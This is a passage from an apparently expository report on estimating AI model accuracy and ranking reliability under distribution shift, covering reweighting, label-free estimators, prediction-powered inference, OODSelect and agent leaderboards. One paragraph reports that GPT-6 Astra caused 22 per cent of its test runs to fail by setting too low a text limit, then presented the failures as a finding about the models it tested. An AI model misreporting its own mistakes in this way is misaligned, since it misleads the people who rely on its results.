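Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Sampling is All You Need*, tried reweighting on language models that write code. They represented each programming task's text as a list of numbers, fitted a probability model to each of two benchmarks, and weighted each task by the ratio of its probabilities under the two models. They then used the weighted results on one benchmark to predict the average score on the other. Across four CodeLlama models, with each benchmark used to predict the other, the predictions were off by 1.1 points on average and 1.9 at most.

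This result is less impressive than it sounds. The main score, CodeBLEU, measures how closely a program resembles a reference solution. Shi and colleagues predicted the share of programs that pass their tests only for the smallest model, with errors of about two points. A simple linear regression predicted the CodeBLEU scores with errors of only 1.7 points. Its errors were equal and opposite in the two directions, as if it had used each collection's average as its prediction for the other. The two collections therefore probably had similar averages to begin with, so the weights had little to correct.

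### Where reweighting fails

Reweighting works only if the test includes every kind of input that appears in use. Kind D in the earlier example, the questions in another language, has no test examples, so its weight would be 0.1 divided by zero. The classifier can help find such gaps because it will label these inputs as coming from use with near certainty. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that test inputs and inputs in use are hard to make overlap when they come from different domains or languages, and they recommend ordinary testing where weights become extreme.

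The method also assumes that accuracy on each kind of input stays the same. Suppose customers' questions of kind B tend to have more steps than those in the test, and model 1 answers only 60 per cent of them correctly instead of 70. Its true accuracy in use is then 0.68, but the reweighted estimate is still 0.72. Dividing kind B into finer categories by number of steps would fix this if the test contains enough of the longer questions, but it would not help if the correct answers had changed (concept drift).

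### Splitting a fall in accuracy by cause

With some labelled inputs from use, an evaluator can measure how much of a fall in accuracy comes from a new mix of inputs and how much from a changed relation between inputs and correct answers. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) compares accuracy on the old and new data after weighting both to a shared mix, which favours inputs that are frequent in both. If an input has frequency p in the old data and q in the new, its frequency in the shared mix is proportional to pq / (p + q).

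The evaluator can do this with the classifier by weighting each old input by the probability that it came from the new data, and each new input by the probability that it came from the old data. Inputs that the classifier can't confidently assign to either set count in both, and inputs that clearly belong to only one set count for little. These weights never exceed 1, unlike those in ordinary reweighting, which can become extreme.

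In the company's case, the shared mix is about 65 per cent A, 30 per cent B and 4 per cent C. If accuracy on B has dropped to 0.60, the fall from 0.892 to 0.680 splits as follows.

| Mix of questions | Accuracy on kind B | Model 1's average | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test mix | 0.70 | 0.892 | |
| Shared mix | 0.70 | 0.845 | 0.047 |
| Shared mix | 0.60 | 0.815 | 0.030 |
| Mix in use | 0.60 | 0.680 | 0.135 |

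Most of the fall, 13.5 points, comes from moving to questions that were rare in the test. Another 4.7 points come from a higher share of hard questions within the range that the test covered well. Worse results on B account for the other 3.0 points. The split isn't exact, because B is 40 per cent of questions in use, so the worse results on B lower the score there by 4 points. Cai and colleagues warn that the division between the two effects of the mix can be somewhat arbitrary.

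Cai and colleagues tested the method by predicting from US census data whether people had jobs, and each diagnosis suggested a different fix. A model trained on data from West Virginia was 70 per cent accurate there and 61 per cent in Maryland. The researchers had deliberately left out people's education, which affects employment and differs between the states. The method correctly attributed much of the drop to a change in the relation between inputs and answers. Adding education to the inputs raised accuracy in Maryland to 70 per cent.

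They also trained a model only on people aged 25 or under. The method attributed the drop in accuracy on the general population to inputs missing from the training data, and new data from all ages raised that accuracy from 66 to 73 per cent. When young people were only over-represented in the training data, the method attributed more of the drop to a change in the mix of people the data did include. Reweighting that data and retraining the model raised accuracy from 69 to 80 per cent.

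For data in tables, accuracy may usually fall because the relation between inputs and labels has changed. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied the same decomposition to census and traffic data from different places and years. Among 169 pairs of data sets where accuracy fell by more than 8 points, a changed relation was the main cause in at least 80 per cent. It explained the whole 16-point fall for a model of taxi journeys moved from New York to Bogotá, but only 13 per cent of a 6-point fall for a model of public health insurance moved from 2010 to 2017.

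Liu and colleagues suspect that tables leave out important facts that vary from place to place, such as local economic conditions. They expect this to happen less with images and text, where the input usually contains most of the information needed for the answer. That is encouraging for reweighting language benchmarks when the questions are self-contained, such as equations to solve. But the answer to "Am I covered for this?" depends on a contract that the question may not include.

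### Estimates that need no new labels

Researchers have also estimated accuracy on new inputs from a model's confidence, which is the highest probability it gives any category when classifying an input. If the model is well calibrated, its average confidence equals its accuracy. But a model that is well calibrated on old data often isn't on new data, so a common variant adds the change in average confidence to the test accuracy. If test accuracy was 0.89 and average confidence falls from 0.93 on the test set to 0.85 on the new inputs, the variant predicts an accuracy of 0.81.

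*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) predicts accuracy using a confidence threshold. Suppose a model gets 892 of 1,000 test items right. The evaluator sets the threshold so that exactly 892 items have a higher confidence, then counts the new inputs above the same threshold. If 750 out of 1,000 exceed it, the predicted accuracy is 75 per cent. The model's confidence scores don't have to be calibrated, but the share of new inputs above the threshold has to match the model's accuracy on them. In the paper's experiments, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

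Another approach is to measure how often models agree with each other on new inputs, which does not require knowing the correct answers. When researchers plot many models' accuracy on new inputs against their accuracy on old ones, the points often lie near a straight line, and the rates at which pairs of models agree often lie near the same line. An evaluator can therefore estimate the line from agreement rates alone and use it to predict accuracy. If pairs that agree on 90 per cent of old inputs agree on 80 per cent of new ones, a model with 90 per cent accuracy on the old inputs should score about 80 per cent on the new. The prediction will be too high if the models make the same mistakes.

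*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten such methods on 29 data sets, using 1,444 trained models. All the data sets contained inputs unlike the training data, and nearly all consisted of images. For each method and data set, Yu and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between the models' predicted and true performance, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relation. The table averages their results over data sets with the same type of shift.

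| What changed | Data sets | Change in average confidence | Threshold on confidence | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial damage, such as blur or noise | 4 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Style, such as sketches for photographs | 5 | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Camera location | 3 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Way of collecting the data | 8 | 0.14 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Focus on the subgroup the models handle worst | 3 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.04 |

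The methods work best on artificially damaged inputs, which earlier studies had mostly used to test them. Their performance varies widely on natural shifts. Agreement ranked models almost perfectly on a new collection of ordinary photographs (0.996), but it tended to rank the better models lower on tissue slides from another hospital (−0.637).

On the worst subgroups, the models were often confidently wrong. In one collection of celebrity portraits, most of the blond people in the training data were women, so models learned to associate blond hair with women and confidently misclassified blond men. Confidence can't reveal this kind of error, and neither can agreement between models if they have all learned the same shortcut. Yu and colleagues found no such failure in subgroups without a misleading association.

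These correlations can also make the methods look more accurate than they are. A method that overestimates every model's accuracy by 20 points can still rank the models perfectly, so even a correlation of 0.9 doesn't show that a method's estimate for any one model is close to that model's true accuracy.

Newer methods use evidence from outside the tested model. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that most existing methods become unreliable under shift because they rely entirely on the tested model, and adds a second, more broadly trained model as a guide. In *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) asked large language models to predict the errors of four text classifiers on product reviews and other texts from 15 domains. Domain rankings based on these predictions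 matched true accuracy better than rankings based on how far the texts had shifted. The language models' rankings were more reliable when accuracy differed widely between domains, which is also when a wrong ranking would do the most harm.

Most of this evidence concerns systems that choose from a fixed list of answers. A language model that writes a paragraph doesn't give a single probability that the paragraph is right, so an evaluator has to use another measure of confidence or another model's judgement instead.

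### Why no method works for every shift

Garg and colleagues prove that no method can determine a system's accuracy on new data from labelled old data and unlabelled new data, however much of each is available, unless something is known about the shift. The same data can fit two situations in which the system's accuracy differs.

Suppose a system diagnoses an illness whenever a scan shows a certain mark. Of 1,000 past patients, 500 were ill and 500 were healthy. The mark appeared in 450 of the ill patients and 150 of the healthy ones, so the system was right about 450 ill patients and 350 healthy ones, or 80 per cent of the total. Another hospital then sends 1,000 scans without diagnoses, and 360 show the mark.

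Perhaps the hospital has a different mix of scans, but illness is as common as before among patients with the mark and among those without it (covariate shift). In the old data, 75 per cent of patients with the mark were ill and 87.5 per cent of those without it were healthy. The system is then right about 270 of the 360 marked patients and 560 of the 640 others, for an accuracy of 83 per cent.

The illness may instead be rarer at the new hospital but look the same as before (label shift). If 100 of the new patients are ill, the mark should appear in 90 of them and in 270 of the 900 healthy patients, 360 in all, as before. The system is now right about 90 ill and 630 healthy patients, an accuracy of 72 per cent.

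The old diagnoses and the new scans are identical in both situations, so a method that uses nothing else must give the same estimate in both. That estimate will be wrong by at least 5.5 points in one of them. Importance weighting by inputs gives 83 per cent because it assumes that the mark's meaning hasn't changed. Methods based on confidence or agreement also rest on assumptions, which are harder to state. If the relation between scans and illness could change in any way, the true accuracy could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent.

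A few labels can show which explanation is right, even when no amount of unlabelled data can. Suppose the hospital diagnosed 20 of the marked patients by other means. It would expect to find about 15 ill if the mark's meaning is unchanged, but only about five if the illness has become rarer.

### Labelling new inputs

The safest estimate comes from labelling a random sample of inputs from use and running the system on them. It needs no assumption about how the inputs differ from the old test. For an expected accuracy p and a margin of error e, at 95 per cent confidence, the number of labels is

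n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

At 80 per cent accuracy, a margin of error of 3 points requires about 683 labels, while 5 points requires 246 and 1 point requires more than 6,100. If an expert needs five minutes for each label, 683 labels take 57 hours.

Prediction-powered inference can reduce the number. It combines a few reliable labels with many cheap predictions, such as grades from another language model, and uses the labels to correct the predictions' average error. Truong and Koyejo give the formula:

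estimate = (average prediction over all new inputs) + (average of label minus prediction over the labelled inputs)

Suppose an automatic grader marks 84 per cent of 10,000 answers correct. Experts check 200 of these answers, chosen at random, and accept 156, while the grader accepts 166 of the same 200. The grader therefore accepts 10 too many, or 5 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 79 per cent. If the grader wrongly accepted 14 answers and wrongly rejected four, the margin of error is 4.2 points, compared with 5.7 for the experts' labels alone. Experts would have to label about 370 answers to reach the same margin without the grader.

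The benefit depends on how reliable the grader is. An unreliable grader adds noise to the estimate but doesn't bias it, because the labels correct the grader's errors on average. If the AI being tested is 80 per cent accurate, a grader that disagrees with the experts on more than about 16 per cent of answers makes this simple version less precise than using the labels alone. Later versions give poor predictions less weight.

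*Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) shows how much the choice of method can matter. It compares several ways of combining labels with auxiliary signals to estimate how accuracy varies across inputs, which is harder than estimating one average. The comparison uses the results of a small language model, Ministral 3B, on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. With 50 to 200 labels, a localised version of prediction-powered inference had about one and a half times the mean squared error of labels alone, while the best method, LACE, had about a fifth.

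Prediction-powered inference requires the labelled inputs to be a random sample of the inputs the system receives in use. If the only labels come from the old test, an evaluator can apply importance weights to the corrections. Truong and Koyejo explain that this "doubly robust" estimate is accurate in large samples if either the predictions or the weights are right. It can still be wrong if the relation between inputs and answers has changed, because the corrections come from old answers. The predictions can come from a grader or from an assessor, a separate model that predicts whether a system will succeed on an input.

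### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on which labels are affordable and how much is known about the shift.

| Situation | Method | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| The test covers every kind of input in use, and only the mix has changed | Reweight the old results | Accuracy on each kind is the same in use |
| New inputs are available but no labels | Threshold on confidence, or agreement | Errors show up in confidence or disagreement as they did before; treat the result as a rough warning |
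| A few hundred labels and a reliable automatic grader | Prediction-powered inference | The labelled inputs are a random sample from use |
| The answers may have changed, or an error would be costly | Label a random sample from use | There is money for several hundred labels |
| Accuracy has fallen and someone must repair the system | Split the fall by cause | Labelled inputs from use overlap with the old data |

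The methods can also be combined. The company in the example would need about 860 random labels to measure model 1's accuracy in use to within 3 points. If accuracy on each kind hasn't changed, it could reweight its old results and reach the same precision with 180 new labels, all on kind C. Another 100 labels each on customers' questions of kinds A and B would reveal any large change in accuracy on those kinds. If a tenth of customers write in a language that the test left out, 100 labels on their questions would measure accuracy on them to within 10 points, which adds about one point of uncertainty to the overall figure.

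## Checking whether a ranking of models carries over to new inputs

A buyer who only has to choose between models may not need an accurate score for any of them. If every model scores ten points lower on customers' questions than on the test, the published scores are all too high, but the model with the highest test score is still the best choice. In the earlier example, the order also changed: model 1 ranked first on the test mix but not on the mix in use. Researchers have checked how often the ranking of real models changes, first with image classifiers and more recently with agents.

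### The ImageNet rebuild

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and for most of the 2010s researchers used it to measure progress in recognising objects. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a second test set by repeating the steps that had produced the first. They took 10,000 photographs from the same website and a similar period, and paid workers to check the labels using the original instructions. They then tested more than 60 models on the new set, including some from before the rise of neural networks.

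Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, equal to about five years of progress. The ranking of the models hardly changed, as this selection shows.

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (large) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet (large) | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
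| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

The model that ranked first on the original test lost its place on the new one, but it had been only 0.4 points ahead of the model that replaced it, and the new accuracies have a margin of error of about 0.9 points. The two models were practically tied on both tests.

Chance can't explain the fall, because a test of 10,000 images has a margin of error of at most one point. Another possibility was that researchers had tuned their models to the old test set over the years and so inflated the scores. The newest models, which came after the most tuning, should then have lost the most. They actually lost slightly less. A straight line described the results well:

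new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

A model that scored one point higher than another on the old test therefore tended to score slightly more than one point higher on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were a little harder. When they kept only the easiest of the photographs they had collected, the models scored almost exactly as they had on the original test. Small decisions about which photographs to keep had changed every model's score by more than ten points but had little effect on the ranking.

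### A line through thousands of models

A rebuilt test shifts the inputs only mildly, because its makers try to copy the original. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same pattern under larger shifts, using more than 3,000 trained models. They measured each model's accuracy on held-out data from the same source as its training data, and again on data from a different distribution. For many pairs of data sets, the models fell close to a line when one accuracy was plotted against the other.

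The line is straightest after a probit transform, which converts an accuracy to a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. An accuracy of 84 per cent becomes 1, and 97.7 per cent becomes 2. If a shift lowers every model by half a unit on this scale, a model at 84 per cent drops to 69 per cent, and a model at 97.7 per cent drops to 93 per cent. The better model loses fewer percentage points, and the ranking stays the same.

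Researchers usually report how closely the points follow the line as R², which is 1 when every point lies exactly on it. For 219 models on the rebuilt ImageNet, R² was 0.996. It was 0.984 for 162 satellite-image classifiers tested on images from later years, even though each model was scored on its accuracy in the region of the world where it did worst.

The fit was looser for photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in new places, with an R² of 0.88 for models pretrained on ImageNet and 0.54 for models trained from scratch. The two groups also followed different lines, so a model from one group could score lower than a model from the other on familiar photographs but higher on new ones. This matters to a buyer choosing between models with very different training data.

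No theorem guarantees that models' accuracies on the old and new data will fall along a line. The usual mathematical bounds only limit the change in each model's accuracy to at most some measure of the distance between the two datasets. If that distance is 0.1, a model with an accuracy of 0.90 on the old data could score anywhere from 0.80 to 1 on the new data, and one with 0.85 could score from 0.75 to 0.95, so either model could score higher than the other.

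Miller and colleagues also found exceptions, most clearly in Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals in which a model has to detect tumours. Models with 95 per cent accuracy on the hospitals they had trained on ranged from about 50 per cent, no better than guessing, to 95 per cent on a new hospital. Their scores on the familiar hospitals did not help in choosing between them. Training the models on heavily altered copies of the images narrowed the range but did not eliminate it.

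### Inverse correlations and the OODSelect search

A ranking can also reverse on new inputs. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found real data sets on which models that did better on familiar inputs did worse on new ones. Researchers often choose which models to study by their scores on familiar data, and Teney and colleagues point out that on such data sets this practice is bound to miss the models that do best on new data. A buyer who keeps only the top five models on a leaderboard runs the same risk.

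The usual explanation is a spurious correlation, a misleading shortcut like the link between blond hair and women in the celebrity portraits. An animal classifier may learn that bobcats appear in daylight at the centre of the picture. Relying more on this pattern makes it more accurate on similar pictures but less accurate on pictures of half-hidden bobcats at night. If most of the new pictures were taken in daylight, the classifier will still have a good average score.

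Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that averages often hide this failure. They took well-known data sets on which accuracy appears to lie on a line and looked for subsets of the new inputs on which it doesn't. Their search method, OODSelect, begins with 710 to 4,200 models, depending on the data set. The models for each data set train on the same data but differ in design, starting point and training settings. The researchers record each model's accuracy on held-back familiar data and whether it classifies each new input correctly.

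The search then looks for a subset of S new inputs on which the correlation between familiar and new accuracy, taken across models, is as low as possible. With up to 146,722 inputs, nobody could try every subset. OODSelect therefore gives each input a weight s between 0 and 1 and adjusts all the weights gradually to minimise

corr(familiar accuracy, weighted new accuracy) + λ · (S − Σs)²

The second term pushes the total weight towards S, and λ sets how strongly. The researchers repeated the search for different values of S. The table gives the largest subset for which they reported a clearly negative correlation, which they defined as −0.3 or lower.

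| Data | Task | New inputs | Largest inverted subset | Share | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Any abnormal finding or none | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% | 1,800 |
| CivilComments | Toxic or not | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% | 710 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | Tumour or normal tissue | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% | 944 |
| VLCS | Objects in photographs | 2,656 | 800 | 30% | 4,200 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | Tumour or normal tissue | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% | 944 |
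| Terra Incognita | Animals on wildlife cameras | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% | 2,980 |
| PACS | Objects in sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% | 2,804 |

In the most striking case, models trained on chest X-rays from four collections were tested on X-rays from a fifth. Across all the new images, the correlation between the models' scores on the old and new collections was 0.86, so a better score on the old collections appeared to predict a better score on the new one. On the selected subset of 55,000 images, the correlation was −0.60. X-rays with no finding made up 39 per cent of the subset and 38 per cent of the whole set, so a change in prevalence was not the cause. The subset over-represented patients with certain conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs.

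The correlation can be negative on three quarters of the images and still strongly positive on the full set if models differ much more on the remaining quarter. Suppose one model is 2 points worse than another on the subset but 15 points better on the rest. Overall it is 0.77 × (−2) + 0.23 × 15, or about 1.9 points better. A correlation shows the direction of a relation and how regular it is, but not how large the differences in accuracy are. A hospital with patients like those in the subset could therefore lose a lot of accuracy or very little by choosing a model from the overall ranking.

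On PACS, where models trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons had to recognise sketches, the ranking was much more reliable. The overall correlation was 0.81, and the inverted subset contained only 250 sketches. When the search had to select 60 per cent of the sketches, the lowest correlation it found was about zero.

### Could the search have created the pattern?

The researchers searched for these subsets, and a search through tens of thousands of images for an unusual group will probably find one. Among 1,800 models, some weaker ones will happen to get certain images right that stronger ones get wrong. A search could pick out those images and make chance results look like a trend.

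Salaudeen and colleagues guarded against this by dividing the models into separate groups. They chose the images using one group and calculated the correlation on another, so that accidents in the first group would not recur in the second. In a stricter check on the X-rays, they also excluded from the final test any family of models used to choose the images. This changed the strength of the correlation but not the conclusion.

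They also compared the selected images with subsets picked in other ways. Random subsets had strong positive correlations, like the full data. The images that most models got wrong had correlations near zero. The search therefore probably hadn't just found hard images or wrong labels, since those would lower the accuracy of good and bad models alike. The images least like the training data often had positive correlations too. A buyer who looked only for strange-looking inputs, for instance with the classifier described in the previous section, could therefore miss the ones that reverse the ranking.

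These checks make chance an unlikely explanation. Users still can't tell whether their own inputs resemble the inverted subset, because the search returns a list of images without a description. The researchers asked AI models to describe what distinguished the selected images and got answers such as "frost; motion blur", but they found the descriptions unreliable. The search also deliberately looks for the worst subset of a given size, so it doesn't estimate how often ordinary users will encounter such a subset. This matters less for the X-rays, where the subset is most of the data.

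The inversions come from models that all learned from the same narrow data and could all pick up the same shortcuts, so they may not occur in other kinds of models. When Salaudeen and colleagues ran general vision-language models on the same subsets without training them on the task, the correlations were positive, from 0.62 on VLCS to 0.94 on the X-rays and 1.00 on the tissue images. They warn that this doesn't prove robustness, because the models may have seen both the old and the new images, or neither, and in either case the distinction between "familiar" and "new" doesn't apply. Buyers of general models therefore need evidence from tests of those models.

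### Agent leaderboards

Much of the recent evidence concerns agents. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging agent leaderboards by predictive validity, which it defines as the correlation between systems' ranks on the leaderboard and their ranks on inputs outside it. It cites an earlier comparison, Exgentic, in which rank correlations between six agent benchmarks ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. With a correlation of 0.32, agents' ranks on one benchmark only weakly predict their ranks on the other.

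Their main example is the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge, a competition with 149 teams in which agents handled maintenance problems for industrial equipment such as chillers and pumps. Teams could see their scores on a public leaderboard, and the organisers then scored entries on hidden scenarios. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) lists a mismatch between public and hidden results among the problems the competition exposed.

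On the planning track, hidden scores were 11.3 points lower on average than public ones. The rank correlation for the 20 teams was 0.69, so the public ranking partly carried over. The 20 teams had only eight different public scores, too few to separate them. On the execution track, the correlation for 13 teams was −0.13, with a 95 per cent interval from about −0.64 to 0.45. That interval rules out close agreement between the public and hidden rankings, but it is consistent with both moderate agreement and a reversal. Patel and colleagues call this result only suggestive in one place, which is the safer reading, but count it as partial support for their position in another.

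The original study of the ImageNet rebuild found that accuracy fell under a modest shift but the order of the models barely changed. The planning track seems to show a weaker version of this pattern. The ImageNet study has also been cited as evidence that rankings don't hold under such a shift, which is the opposite of what it found.

Patel and colleagues describe three tests of how far a ranking carries over, though they ran no new experiments. The mildest compares agents' ranks on a random part of a benchmark with their ranks on the rest. A harder one ranks them on some kinds of equipment and tests them on another. The hardest tests them on tasks that evaluators have reworded without changing the meaning, for instance by renaming a chiller or adding irrelevant details. They predict a correlation below 0.85 on at least two of the three tests, and say they will publish their position as refuted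 if their conditions fail.

Noise can push a correlation below the 0.85 threshold even when the inputs have not changed. Suppose a test's scores would correlate at only 0.8 with scores on a fresh sample of equally many similar tasks. A correlation of 0.8 on a new kind of equipment would then be no evidence of a shift, but it would still count as support for the prediction because it is below the threshold. The mildest of the three tests can provide a baseline for comparison.

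They also suggest a new score for ranking individual agents:

PV = α · (average score) − β · (variation in rank across the tests) − γ · (interquartile range of scores)

The interquartile range is the gap between the scores a quarter and three quarters of the way up the list. The weights α, β and γ are still to be fitted. Penalising agents whose rank varies a lot is reasonable, but the last term gives odd results when tasks are marked pass or fail. An agent that passes 70 per cent of tasks has a range of 1 and gets the full penalty, while one that passes 20 per cent has a range of 0 and gets no penalty. Measuring predictive validity doesn't depend on this formula.

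### Leading models on different kinds of work

The ranking of leading models in late 2026 also depends on the task. In Lee's figures, GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by two points on Epoch AI's overall index but trails it on software engineering. The overall lead is no larger than the difference between two published scores for Fable 5.1, which Lee gives as 164 and Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give as 166.

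The same two models had equal average scores on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, which test things that automatically graded benchmarks tend to leave out. A model's score is the share of items it satisfies on a checklist that Epoch AI would apply to an employee's work. Hong and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the text limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22 per cent of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a finding about the models. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having plenty of examples of Epoch AI's house style. In general, models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on those requiring judgement.

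The test was too small to show that the two tied models are equally good at this work. Mantell and Stewart report that it used 11 tasks. If the difference between the models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error on the average difference is about 17 points, so one model could be well ahead without the test showing it. Hong and colleagues also dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first attempt. The average therefore describes the harder part of the work, and a company that mostly needs simple charts would learn little from it. A ranking also can't show whether the winner is good enough for the job, and in Hong's later round neither of the top two models on the index was good enough.

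Mercor, a company that publishes AI benchmarks, extended GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations. The company lists five models' scores on both versions.

| Model | Original version | Extended version |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
| Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% |
| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% |

Fable 5 goes from last to first, and the rank correlation is −0.2, or 0.6 without Fable 5. The other four models are within 1.5 points of each other on the original version, so their order there may be mostly noise. With only five models, the interval around −0.2 runs from roughly −0.9 to 0.8, which excludes almost nothing. Fable 5's scores are more informative than the correlation, because it was almost 6 points behind the next model on the original version and 2.4 points ahead of the next model on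 the new one.

### How to check a ranking

A buyer can test whether a ranking carries over by running the candidate models on a random sample of inputs from the intended use. Every model should attempt the same inputs, because this makes differences between models easier to detect. For agents, the buyer also has to decide whether to compare models or complete systems. The software around a model, often called a scaffold, can affect its results, and the buyer will use the two together.

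The old and new tests must not share items, since shared items would inflate the agreement between their rankings. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (October 2026) compares its ranking of models with rankings from outside benchmarks. Its own data included a small version of one of these, a coding benchmark, which it removes before comparing against the full version.

The buyer then ranks the models on each test and calculates Spearman's rank correlation. If no models are tied, the formula is

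ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n · (n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. A value of −1 means that the order is reversed.

Suppose the company with the customers' questions has six candidate models instead of two. The figures are again invented, and for simplicity they are the models' exact accuracies. The models appear in order of their old test scores.

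| | Old test | Mix in use | Kind A | Kind B | Kind C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.892 | 0.720 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Model 3 | 0.887 | 0.752 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Model 4 | 0.859 | 0.738 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Model 2 | 0.845 | 0.816 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Model 5 | 0.755 | 0.630 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Model 6 | 0.654 | 0.520 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| ρ with old test, all six | | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
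| ρ with old test, top four | | −0.80 | 1.00 | −0.80 | −1.00 |

The correlation between the old ranking and the ranking on the mix in use is 0.49 across all six models, but −0.80 among the four serious candidates. The first figure makes the old ranking seem somewhat useful only because it includes models 5 and 6, which are worse than the others on both tests and which the company would never buy. The buyer should therefore calculate the correlation for the shortlist, even though a longer list would give a steadier figure.

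An interval for the correlation is essential, and the right kind depends on what the company wants to know. If it wants to know about these particular models, it can draw a new sample of the same size from its labelled questions, allowing repeats, and recalculate every model's accuracy and the correlation. It does this a thousand times or more, and the middle 95 per cent of the correlations give the interval. The same resamples show how often each model comes first, which may be more useful than the correlation.

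Someone who wants to know whether a leaderboard predicts the order of models in general has to treat the tested models as a sample too. An approximate interval for n models is

tanh(artanh(ρ) ± 1.96 / √(n − 3))

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent and artanh its inverse. For an observed correlation of 0.8, it gives these ranges.

| Models compared | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 5 | −0.28 to 0.99 |
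| 10 | 0.34 to 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.55 to 0.92 |
| 50 | 0.67 to 0.88 |

Many comparisons of leading models include fewer than ten, so they can rarely settle whether a leaderboard is reliable.

To check whether a low correlation comes from the new inputs or only from noise, the company can draw a random set of old test items as large as its new sample and compare the models' ranks on that set with their ranks on the remaining old items. If this correlation is also low, the old test was never precise enough to rank these models, and noise alone may explain the low correlation on the new inputs.

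For the purchase, the difference between the two best candidates matters more than the full ranking. If two models answer the same 400 questions and only one of them is correct on 30 per cent of the questions, the difference in their accuracies has a margin of error of about 5 points. That is small enough to confirm model 2's 9.6-point lead over model 1. Models 3 and 4 are only 1.4 points apart, and separating them would take almost 6,000 questions, so the company would do better to choose between those two on price.

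The last step is to repeat the comparison within slices, which are subsets of inputs that share a stated feature. In the example, the old ranking holds exactly for routine questions (A), but switching to questions about unusual contracts (C) reverses the top four. The overall correlation doesn't show either fact. Slices contain fewer inputs, so their intervals are wider. A random sample of 400 customers' questions would include about 80 of kind C, and each model's accuracy on them would have a margin of error of around 10 points. That is still precise enough to show that model 2 (0.70) is better than model 1 (0.30) on these questions.

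If the company checks 20 slices, one or more may show a reversal by chance. It should confirm any surprising result on fresh questions before acting on it. The OODSelect subsets were tested on models that had not been used to choose them for the same reason. If a reversal is confirmed and the company can recognise the kind of question when it arrives, it can send routine questions to model 1 and all others to model 2. Its accuracy would then be 0.856, compared with 0.816 for model 2 alone.

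## Breaking a score down by kind of input

A system that labels faces as male or female can be 90 per cent accurate overall and still misclassify some groups far more often than others. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) describes one that misclassified 34.5 per cent of darker-skinned women but only 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. The example comes from *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), an audit of commercial products.

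A reader can use these two error rates to calculate that the system would be about 82 per cent accurate on photographs split evenly between the two groups, and 65.5 per cent accurate on photographs of darker-skinned women alone. The 90 per cent average is not enough to calculate either figure. Burnell and colleagues add that the system's accuracy would rise sharply on a test of light-skinned faces only.

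### Publishing the result on every item

Burnell and colleagues propose four guidelines:

- Break results down by features that seem likely to affect performance or have already done so, and explain any averaging.
- Design benchmarks to test specific abilities, vary the important features systematically and label every item with its features.
- Publish each system's result on each item.
- Publish information about each item, including its correct answer and feature labels.

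The last two let readers break scores down in ways the evaluator never thought of. For example, a hospital could sort published X-ray results by make of scanner if it could also see the images or their labels.

Few researchers publish this much detail. Burnell and colleagues cite a 2018 finding that only 4 per cent of papers at top AI venues fully reported their results. A small, more recent audit suggests that full reporting is still rare in at least one field. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examined 16 sources that claimed a compressed language model (a smaller, cheaper version) performed as well as the original. None had published item-level results for the tasks behind that claim, though three had published them for other tasks. Item-level results for a benchmark of a few thousand items would take up a few megabytes.

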